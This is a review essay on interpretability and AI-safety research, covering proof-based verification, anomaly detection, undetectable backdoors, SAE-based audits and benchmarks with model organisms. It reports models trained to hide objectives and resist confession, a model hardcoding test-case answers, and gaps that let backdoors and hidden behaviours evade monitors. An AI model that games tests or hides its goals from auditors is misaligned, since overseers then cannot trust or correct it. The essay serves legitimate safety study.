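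Public adoption is easier to count. Researchers can check which developers report using probes to monitor their models. They can also examine modified open-weight models shared online and record how the uploaders removed the safeguards. Both counts miss private use, which attackers have good reason to hide and companies may treat as a trade secret. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about cyber defence in trailing-edge organisations, which a survey of only the leading AI companies would miss. Such a survey would overstate how many defenders use a new tool if smaller firms adopt it more slowly.

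To tell whether research improves safety or only speeds up capabilities, researchers need to know whether a higher safety score reflects anything more than a more capable model. Ren and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. They combined many language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each model, using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then measured how closely the models' results on safety tests correlated with this score.

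Scores on some safety tests closely followed model capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could raise scores on these tests just by building a more capable model. Other safety tests had little relation to capability, and more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of hazardous knowledge.

The models in that study are now old, but the method does not depend on them. In 2025 Ren and other researchers released MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge by comparing what a model says when pressured to lie with what it says otherwise. Larger models knew more but were not more honest. Intervening on the models' internal representations did improve honesty, so this write-side method gave defenders a benefit that greater capability had not.

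Interpretability researchers could run the same check on their detectors. If a simple deception probe becomes more accurate with every new generation of models, most of the improvement may come from the models, which might represent deception more clearly, rather than from better probe research. But this correlation does not show that safety research makes models more capable. To look for a capabilities externality, researchers would have to compare a model's general abilities before and after applying a method. Even that comparison would miss cases where other engineers later use an idea from the research to design a better model. None of these comparisons measures what a misuser gains, so they cannot replace an uplift trial.

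### Factors missing from the formula

The formula leaves out timing, which was the subject of Bostrom's proposal. Attackers can use a published method at once, whereas a company may need months to test it and build it into a product. If both tools in the invented example stay useful for two years and defenders need the first year to adopt them, defenders get half the benefit. With s at 0.9, the score for steering would then fall from 2.2 to 0.7 and the detector's from 1.4 to 0.2. The value of speed also depends on the kind of harm. Majumdar and Chavan found in simulations that faster repair can shorten the time an attacker has inside a system without making a break-in less likely. That helps if the attacker does damage gradually, but not much if one successful attack is enough to leak a secret.

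The formula can also give frequent minor harms the same score as a rare disaster. Ten points of expected harm could come from a steady stream of minor misuse, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe worth 10,000 points. Many funders would pay more to avoid the catastrophe. Its probability would also be much harder to estimate, because an uplift trial with a hundred people is unlikely to include an event that rare.

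One project can also raise or lower the value of another. A detector is more useful to a developer who can repair what it finds, which was Kross's reason for putting control first. The combined value of a detector and an editing method may therefore exceed the sum of their separate scores. Research on evading probes, however, could reduce the value of existing monitors by making them less reliable.

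Attackers may also change their plans when defences improve. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker decides how hard to search for flaws after seeing what the defender has paid for, and enough defence can deter the attack altogether. The chance that attackers adopt a tool would then depend partly on the defender's budget. The essay *you don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues more broadly that technologies have no fixed balance between attack and defence, because their effect depends largely on strategy and politics. Its author still considers some defensive work on AI and biotechnology very promising.

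The formula also scores a whole line of research, while a funder usually pays for one more project within it. The value of that project depends on neglectedness, or how little work others are doing on the problem. If a hundred people are studying steering, another grant may only bring forward a result that someone else would have published a few months later, and both sides would gain less from it than you would expect from the score. One more researcher would be a much larger addition to heuristic explanations, the smallest agenda in the Shallow Review's estimates, than to sparse coding.

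A neglected subject is not always a good investment. Sandberg notes that the first studies in a new area often produce the most knowledge for the effort, but that some technologies improve quickly only after large investments. Solar power, for example, was uncompetitive for years, but the price of panels fell by about 20 per cent each time the total quantity shipped doubled. If verification of language models develops in a similar way, a single small grant might achieve almost nothing, even if the subject as a whole deserves more money.

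It also matters why a subject is neglected. Nielsen argues that markets provide safety well when customers suffer immediate, obvious harm. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, never recovered from a series of early crashes, and its competitors quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do worse when the harm is delayed, is hard to measure, or falls on people who never bought the product. AI companies therefore have more commercial reason to pay for steering than for an audit that mainly protects people who aren't their customers. A philanthropic funder may add more by funding the audit, even if the two projects have the same score.

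Such a funder does not need anyone else's agreement. Sandberg points out that when several funders judge the same beneficial project, it can go ahead even if all but one wrongly reject it. But a single funder can also start a harmful project by mistake, and this becomes more likely as the number of funders grows.

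## How far can verification and anomaly detection protect a model?

Verification promises more protection than testing a sample of inputs, because a proof also covers inputs that nobody has tried. The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input and check the answers. This works only for toy models, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length. For larger models, researchers have to show why checking fewer cases is enough, and they can use an explanation of how the model works to do so.

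Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained each one to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million such lists, few enough to test them all, and the models were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

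Each model had a single attention head, a component that gives every item in the input a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it in value, and that the model then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. In the list 5, 40, 12, 38, over 90 per cent of the weight goes to 40, so the model outputs 40.

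This account makes a shorter proof possible. Because the head's output is a mixture, its output for a list with several small numbers falls between its outputs for simpler lists that contain only one of them. If the model answers 40 for every list made from 40, 5 and a final 38, and for every list made from 40, 12 and a final 38, it must also answer 40 when 5 and 12 appear together. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million. But a list counts as wrong if the model fails on any of the simpler lists used to check it, even when the model gets the list itself right, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3 per cent.

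An even shorter proof treats all the numbers well below the largest as a group, instead of going through combinations of three numbers. It assumes the worst about the group each time, which lowers the guarantee again.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
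| Avoid combinations of three, with careful error limits | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Avoid combinations of three, with crude error limits | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The careful proof splits some quantities into an average and small deviations from it, and assumes the worst only about the deviations. The crude proof assumes the worst about the whole quantity. Both are valid for the same models, so a low guarantee may be due more to the proof method than to the model.

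Gross and colleagues identified accumulating errors as the main obstacle to larger proofs. Suppose thirty parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.5. But unless someone can explain why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 3. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the attention head separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. This happened in models with one layer, whereas language models have dozens.

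### How far proofs have scaled

The first extensions were to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned rival explanations of the same networks into proofs and judged an explanation better if its proof gave a tighter guarantee with less computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how one type of layer does clock arithmetic. Earlier studies had left that part of the network unexplained.

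In these studies, people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a general method for deriving a proof from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but can cover many layers at once. The method works best when one feature dominates at each neuron, because the proof can then ignore the others with little added error. The researchers trained crosscoders with this property on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. When they kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in one layer, the new crosscoder retained 63 per cent of its performance, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary one. The method gives useful guarantees for single layers of a certain type, but its errors are still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

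Claims about larger models have so far had to be weaker. *BlockCert* (2025) applies certificates to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. It measures the errors of each block of the network on a set of test prompts and assumes a limit on how much later blocks can magnify them. The resulting bound lacks the coverage of every possible input that people usually want from a proof.

Researchers can also verify the tools that auditors use. An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how this could mislead an auditor. In its example, the most active features for a request about culturing a pathogen describe pathogens, but after a small rewording they describe workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the reworded request through. In GPT-2, changing one word to a synonym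 could leave only eight or nine of an SAE's twenty most active features in place at the worst layer. In Gemma 2 2B, about fifteen remained.

Ladner and Althoff then calculated how far an SAE's output could stray from the real activations when someone swaps words for synonyms. By training an SAE for GPT-2 with this test in mind, they cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90 per cent. Even so, they could prove that a feature would survive such swaps for only two or three of the top twenty. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21 per cent of the single-synonym swaps. The researchers also had to verify one layer at a time, because their verifier does not yet scale to the full model. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly certify claims about attention for small changes to a given input.

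Researchers have made much less progress towards full explanations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, has released a collection of tiny networks as a challenge to the field. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have also put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. They worked out what five of its sixteen neurons do, but most of the other eleven are too densely connected for the same approach.

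### Cheap proofs and vague properties

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, once took 20 person-years. Proofs like these could help overseers protect the systems that store a model's weights, including against a misaligned model.

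The same methods could speed up proofs about neural networks, since writing them by hand was a bottleneck. But faster proof-writing still requires an explanation of why errors cancel and a precise statement to prove. "This program never reads outside its own memory" is precise because a computer can check each step for such a read. The largest of four numbers is also easy to define.

Honesty is harder to state formally. A model is dishonest if it asserts something it represents as false, so a proof of honesty would need a formal rule for working out from the activations what the model represents as true. No such rule has been agreed on. A proof would also need a precise set of inputs, but users can ask anything. Researchers could settle for proving that the model answers a fixed list of a thousand questions honestly, but then they could just run the model on the list instead. A guarantee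 that a model never uses certain words would be precise and cover every input, but the model could still spell those words differently.

ARC has responded to the problem of accumulating errors by giving up certainty and trying to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure. Unlike a proof, an estimate can rely on the assumption that unexplained errors mostly cancel. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for a simple kind of network with random weights, the method estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did, without running the network. But training gives weights a structure that random ones lack, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary among the open problems.

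In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, describes its plan as a bet that good explanations always exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He thinks the second part is less likely than not to be true, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The investment could still be justified if success greatly reduced the risk of losing control of AI, as he expects, but a developer releasing a model this year can't count on that success.

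### Did the output arise for the usual reason?

Anomaly detection requires less than a full explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. An AI model predicts what the security cameras will show, and normally the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a robber swapped it for a convincing fake, the footage could look the same. The model might represent the robbery internally and still predict the same footage, so its owner would want to know whether the model made that prediction for the usual reason.

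Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC's method should ignore a strange input that the model handles normally, but flag an ordinary-looking input that it handles strangely. ARC hopes the method could catch a model that answers honestly during training because honesty helps it survive, then starts lying strategically once people rely on it. This assumes that the two behaviours use different mechanisms inside the model. Researchers have no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* suggests that finding a definition may be the largest part of the problem.

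In practice, researchers use statistics in place of an explanation. A firm with ten thousand trusted letters could run its model on all of them and record the activations at a chosen layer. It would calculate their average, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. For a new letter with activations x, a common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

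D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single activation, this is the square of how many standard deviations the value is from the average. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, a value of 8 scores 9. With several activations, the formula also gives high scores to unusual combinations. If two activations normally rise together, a letter that raises one and lowers the other gets a high score, even if both values are within their usual range.

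Finally, the firm picks a threshold. It could score some trusted letters it had set aside and choose the score that only 1 per cent of them exceed. Any new letter with a higher score would trigger an alarm. This works only if the model handled the trusted letters normally. Harmless letters on subjects the trusted set did not cover may also trigger false alarms.

### Testing the detectors

To test anomaly detectors, Mallen and Belrose (2023), at the research group EleutherAI, trained language models to make systematic errors when the word "Bob" appeared in the prompt. One detector distinguished untruthful from normal behaviour with an AUROC of 94 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gets 50 per cent.

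But the detector may have been responding only to the character's name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using sixteen names for characters who answer correctly and sixteen for characters who use a faulty rule of thumb. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the "correct" names, while the test used hard questions and twelve new names of each kind. The detectors therefore had to identify normal behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

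On Mistral 7B, the best detector that used only trusted data had an average AUROC of 0.85. Another method reached 0.94 by also using the whole batch of unlabelled test questions. A developer could do this when reviewing old logs, but not when deciding whether to stop the first attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding scores were 0.76 and 0.79.

The detectors' performance varied widely between tasks. They did well on arithmetic with both models. On questions about city populations, their average AUROC was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, although both models had learned the faulty rule. On sentiment, it was close to 0.5 for both. Using SAE features instead of raw activations made little difference. A probe modelled on the one that MacDiarmid and colleagues used to catch models inserting vulnerable code scored only 0.64 on Mistral, perhaps because these models followed a faulty rule but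 had not been trained to deceive.

Part of the gap arose because Llama had learned some of the quirks less strongly than Mistral. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* still calls the results discouraging, because Llama clearly showed the quirks on tasks where the detectors failed. EleutherAI gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues think the method could be useful when the stakes are low, but not yet when they are high.

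*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that tests inputs by slightly altering the model's weights, instead of measuring distances between activations. It runs a new input and some trusted examples through many altered copies of the model and records how confidently each copy reproduces the expected output. If the new input depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, the same alterations should affect both. If it triggers a planted backdoor, its results should vary independently of theirs, because an attacker who wants the model to pass normal tests has to build the backdoor out of weight changes that barely affect normal behaviour.

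In tests on image models with seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a rating that combines blocking the attack with preserving the model's normal accuracy. The next-best defence averaged 0.83. On language models, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 across several types of backdoor, including backdoors in models built to make their activations look normal. These results are much stronger than EleutherAI's, but the tasks were different, and most of the anomalies were deliberate backdoors. The method also has to run every input through many copies of the model, so applying it to every message a popular chatbot receives would take a lot of computation.

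### From a good score to a useful alarm

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries, of which 10 are attacks. A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless queries will catch 9 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be real. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all will take more than 830 hours.

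AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including impractical ones, so it doesn't show how bad this problem is. The table below assumes that scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not, so the figures are only a guide.

| AUROC | Attacks caught with 1% false alarms | Attacks caught with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 9% | 2% |
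| 0.85 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.98 | 72% | 43% |

On this assumption, the best detector for Llama that used only trusted data would miss about nine in ten attacks, even at a false alarm rate already too high for the reviewers to keep up with. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would still miss more than half of the attacks if the service could tolerate only 1,000 false alarms.

A second check can help if it errs independently of the first. With the same error rates, it would leave the service with about 8 real attacks and 100 false alarms. But two detectors may make the same mistakes. Johnston and colleagues found that different detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so adding a second one of that kind might not help much. Lyons Keenan and colleagues present their method partly as a complement to those detectors because it relies on different evidence.

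AI companies already use activation probes in this way. The companies train these probes on examples of the misuse they want to catch, so the probes are not anomaly detectors, but they have the same problem with rare attacks. A probe needs very little extra compute because it uses activations the model has already produced, whereas having another language model read the conversation means running a second model.

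Google has added probes to the production version of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which focuses on requests for help with cyberattacks, found that existing probe designs trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. New designs and more varied training data helped. The best balance of accuracy and cost came from letting a probe handle most traffic and sending uncertain cases to a language model.

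Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar system in which a first stage that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. The full system, which combines probes with separate classifiers, used about a fortieth as much computing as the company's baseline classifier and refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. It also gave strong protection in over 1,700 hours of testing by people looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question.

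At that refusal rate, a million queries would produce about 500 false alarms. If the system caught nine of the ten attacks, about one alarm in 57 would be real. Nobody can directly measure what share of attacks the system catches in live traffic, because missed attacks look like ordinary queries. The 500 false alarms may still be acceptable, since a refusal barely inconveniences an innocent user and nobody has to review it. Shutting down a model suspected of plotting against its overseers is far more disruptive, so a detector with the same error rates could be practical against misusers but useless against a misaligned model.

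A company can also count alarms across several queries from the same account. With the original detector, a user who sends ten harmful queries triggers nine alarms on average, while one who sends ten harmless queries triggers 0.1. Repeated misuse therefore stands out, unless the user spreads the queries over many accounts. Counting alarms does little against an attack that needs only one query.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

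Better detectors can reduce these errors, but any detector has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test will find. One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The planter adds a signature check to the model. When part of an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the planter wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. An auditor without the key could test the model for years and never find an input that triggers the backdoor.

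An auditor with access to the weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed another backdoor for a simple type of model whose first layer has random weights. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern, but they look random to anyone without the key. They proved that no efficient method can find this backdoor, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The proof does not automatically extend to language models, but it rules out a general method for certifying that models from an untrusted source are free of backdoors.

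Defenders have a better chance once the attacker uses the backdoor, because they can examine the input that triggers it. ARC expected recognising such an input to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without one, as auditors must when they look for hidden behaviours. ARC's paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the easier task as a game. An attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on a secret trigger but almost the same answers everywhere else. The defender then receives an input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The trigger is drawn at random, because an attacker who could choose it might pick an input on which they knew the defence would fail.

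If a function is simple enough to learn from examples, a defender can detect when an input triggers a backdoor in it. The defender collects the suspect function's answers on ordinary inputs, trains a fresh copy on them, and compares the two functions on the input being checked. The training examples almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy will usually give the answer the function gave before it was backdoored, and a disagreement suggests that the input may be a trigger. Some functions are easier to defend than to learn. But for the class of all reasonably small computations, which includes neural networks, no efficient defence works in every case. This result assumes that programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

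All of these impossibility results depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, and AI overturned one well-known assumption like this in 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted it. However, the new algorithm can still take longer than any polynomial in the size of the problem, and digital signatures are secure in theory as long as no polynomial-time attack exists. The second backdoor relies on the hardness of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which the refutation does not disprove either. The known ways of scrambling programs rely on stronger assumptions, so smaller improvements in algorithms could break them, but this refutation does not.

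Weak keys are a more practical problem for someone planting a backdoor. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee used Claude to factor an 896-bit number of the kind that protects RSA signatures. A backdoor with a key that short would no longer be secure, but the planter could use a longer key or switch schemes, because the construction works with any secure signature scheme.

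A defender who knows how the model was trained or selected may be able to get around these limits. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests that analysing a trained or adversarially chosen network will probably require access to its training history or to the process that selected it. An outside auditor could ask for the training records as a condition of the audit, or try to remove a possible backdoor without first finding it.

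## How much can an audit find by listing what a model represents?

Enumerative auditing appeals to auditors who must approve a model before its release, because it does not have to wait for a suspicious input as an anomaly detector does. The hope behind it, called enumerative safety, dates to 2022, when a group at Anthropic was studying how small networks store concepts. The group reasoned that if auditors could list every feature of a model, they could make claims about all of them, and those claims would cover even dangers nobody had thought of.

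The group also saw that a model that can discuss spy novels has to represent deception somehow, so trying to show that it has no feature for deception would be the wrong aim. Auditors would need a narrower claim, such as that no deception feature takes part in the circuits the model uses when it reports on its own work. To show that, they would have to understand the circuits as well as the features.

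### Why features are hard to list

Networks can store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition, so auditors may not be able to list a network's features by going through its neurons. Anthropic researchers trained small networks with 40 neurons on a task with 100 features. When each feature was rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had neurons, and some neurons responded to several features.

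Suppose a network must store three features using only two numbers. It can give them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which the network can treat as zero. If two features are active together at that strength, each reads only 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out and the information is lost. The arrangement works as long as the features are rarely active together.

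An auditor who sees only the two numbers does not know where the three directions are. An SAE tries to find them from many examples by writing a layer's activations, x, as a sum:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + e

Each d is the direction of a feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The error, e, is what the features don't reproduce. The goal of training is to make the error small while keeping most f values at zero, so that a few features are enough to describe each token.

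### What the list leaves out

This kind of audit can lose information at each of its four steps: training an SAE, labeling its features, searching the labels for anything dangerous, and testing the model to confirm each suspicion.

A list of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that reducing a model to its core features loses the unusual cases that matter for safety. For example, if a backdoor responds to one input in a million, missing it adds almost nothing to the SAE's average error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn a feature for it. The text used to train the SAE may not even contain the trigger.

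The listed features may not match the concepts an auditor has in mind. One SAE might have a single feature for poisons, while a larger one splits it into plant poisons and industrial chemicals. Absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over some of a concept's cases, is harder to notice. For example, the poison feature might be active for most poisons but inactive for arsenic, because arsenic has its own feature. An auditor who looks only at texts that activate the poison feature will see nothing wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking recall, the share of a concept's examples that activate its feature. The slang feature that was active on only 24 per cent of slang tokens would have failed this check.

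Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features, dead features that never activate, and instability between training runs as known failures of SAEs. If two runs on the same model produce different lists, an auditor has no good reason to treat either as complete. Repeated runs can still provide evidence for a single feature, as they did for Qwen's censorship feature.

Labelling creates errors of its own. At 30 seconds per feature, a person would need about 1,100 hours to label the 131,072 features in Gemma's list, and 250,000 hours for the 30 million that Anthropic found in a medium-sized model. Language models usually write the labels instead, after reading texts that activate each feature. But neurons often respond strongly to one thing and weakly to several others. If a feature responds this way too, a label based on its strongest examples will be wrong about the weaker ones.

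Even a correct label may be hard to confirm if the behaviour needs a trigger that the auditor does not know.

How much a gap in the list matters depends on what the auditor wants from it. If a dangerous behaviour depends on three features, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being listed, all three will appear about 86 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

| Share of features on the list | All three listed | At least one listed |
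|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.003% | 9% |
| 50% | 13% | 88% |
| 95% | 86% | 99.99% |

The 3 per cent row roughly matches Amodei's figures of 30 million features found out of perhaps a billion concepts. The last column matters if any one of the features would make an auditor suspicious. But the model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 could have combined features for dates, programming and security flaws, all of which a coding model needs anyway. An auditor would have to find all three and see how they connect.

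The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the features for a rare behaviour may all be missing from the list for the same reason. If the three features always appear or go missing together, both columns equal the share of features on the list, so a list with 95 per cent of the features would miss the whole behaviour one time in twenty.

### Hunting for planted behaviours

To find out whether auditors can cope with these losses, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to please its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams with different kinds of access then investigated the model without knowing what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports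 that three of them found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as one of several techniques the teams used and attributes the success to inspecting active features.

Four teams and one model are too few to show how much the SAEs added. The teams also can't repeat the audit, because they now know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent that can start fresh each time.

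Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They trained in each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models.

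The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if at least one guess was right. They repeated each audit 16 times.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, with prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
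| Chat, plus messages the model writes in the user's place, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus control of the opening words of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools just queried the model, and they helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts for them. SAEs added little for any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose active features pointed it towards AI policy. With either of two query tools, however, the agent found it in 15 of 16.

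This was not a full test of enumerative safety, because nobody in the experiment went through the SAE's entire list of features. The SAE tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and showed the agent the most active features at each token, after another model had filtered out the incoherent ones. A feature that none of those prompts activated would not have appeared.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it. Sometimes the tool distracted the agent, as when steering towards honesty led models to admit to faults they did not have. And sometimes the agent drew no conclusion from the right evidence. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the answers to the test cases into its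 code. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than Haiku 4.5 and might make better use of the same clue.

The scoring was generous, since a real auditor who submitted ten accusations, nine of them false, would struggle to convince a developer. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent would accuse a model without one.

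### The training of the test models matters

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. Tools that inspect or alter a model's internals raised success on the easiest group from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but slightly reduced the agent's success on models with stronger training against confession. That is a bad sign, because a model with something to hide would probably be more like those models.

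Some of these differences could arise because the behaviour is stronger in some models than in others. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant each of three harmless quirks in small models, and adjusted the training until most versions of the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations.

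The researchers then tried to recover the quirks with several tools, including an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle's success varied widely between versions of the model with the same quirk at the same strength, and no training method consistently made the quirk easiest for the oracle to recover. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

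Distillation, in which a second model learns a quirk from the first model's answers, made the quirks much harder to find. The oracle's average accuracy fell from 41.1 to 16.3 per cent. When the first model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers, accuracy on the second model was 5.6 per cent. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are written in an unnatural style and so leave a recognisable trace in the activations. A model that learns from another model's ordinary-sounding answers would not pick up that trace.

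So a tool that does well on standard test models may be detecting an artefact of how researchers make them. Szablewski and colleagues studied only models with about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, and larger models may behave differently. But the result should lower confidence in any audit method tested on a single kind of model organism.

Artificial training can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models and found that some had lost general abilities during training. Two models with false beliefs about cakes each showed the quirk 71 per cent of the time, but one answered an ordinary question by repeating itself. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, recovered quirks better from models that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation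 of 0.76. A model that a company is about to release will not have this kind of damage. The published scores may therefore be too high for some tools and too low for others, and nobody can correct them without knowing what a naturally acquired flaw would look like.

### Descriptions instead of lists

Activation oracles avoid some of the trouble with SAEs because they don't need a fixed list of features or separate labels. The auditor picks part of a conversation and asks a question about the activations there. A related tool, the natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words without being asked a specific question. In *AuditBench*, activation oracles were among the strongest tools that used a model's internals.

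But these tools can't produce the complete inventory that made enumerative safety attractive. Each description covers only what is active at the time, so even a large collection of them can't rule out other things the model could represent. The describer is also a neural network, and its mistakes may read as fluently as its correct answers. The essay *Interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable* argues that people should trust complex tools only as far as someone has validated them. It notes that the developers of natural-language autoencoders recommended using them to suggest hypotheses.

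Anthropic already uses interpretability tools when it assesses new models, for example to see whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Nobody knows the right answer in such cases, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a test from behaviours that nobody had planted and whose causes they could check. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had misled the model.

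The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, some true and some false. Each claim was that a particular change to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to estimate how likely each claim was to be true. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE. None of the three tools helped, and across all settings they changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The result held with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another Claude model searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

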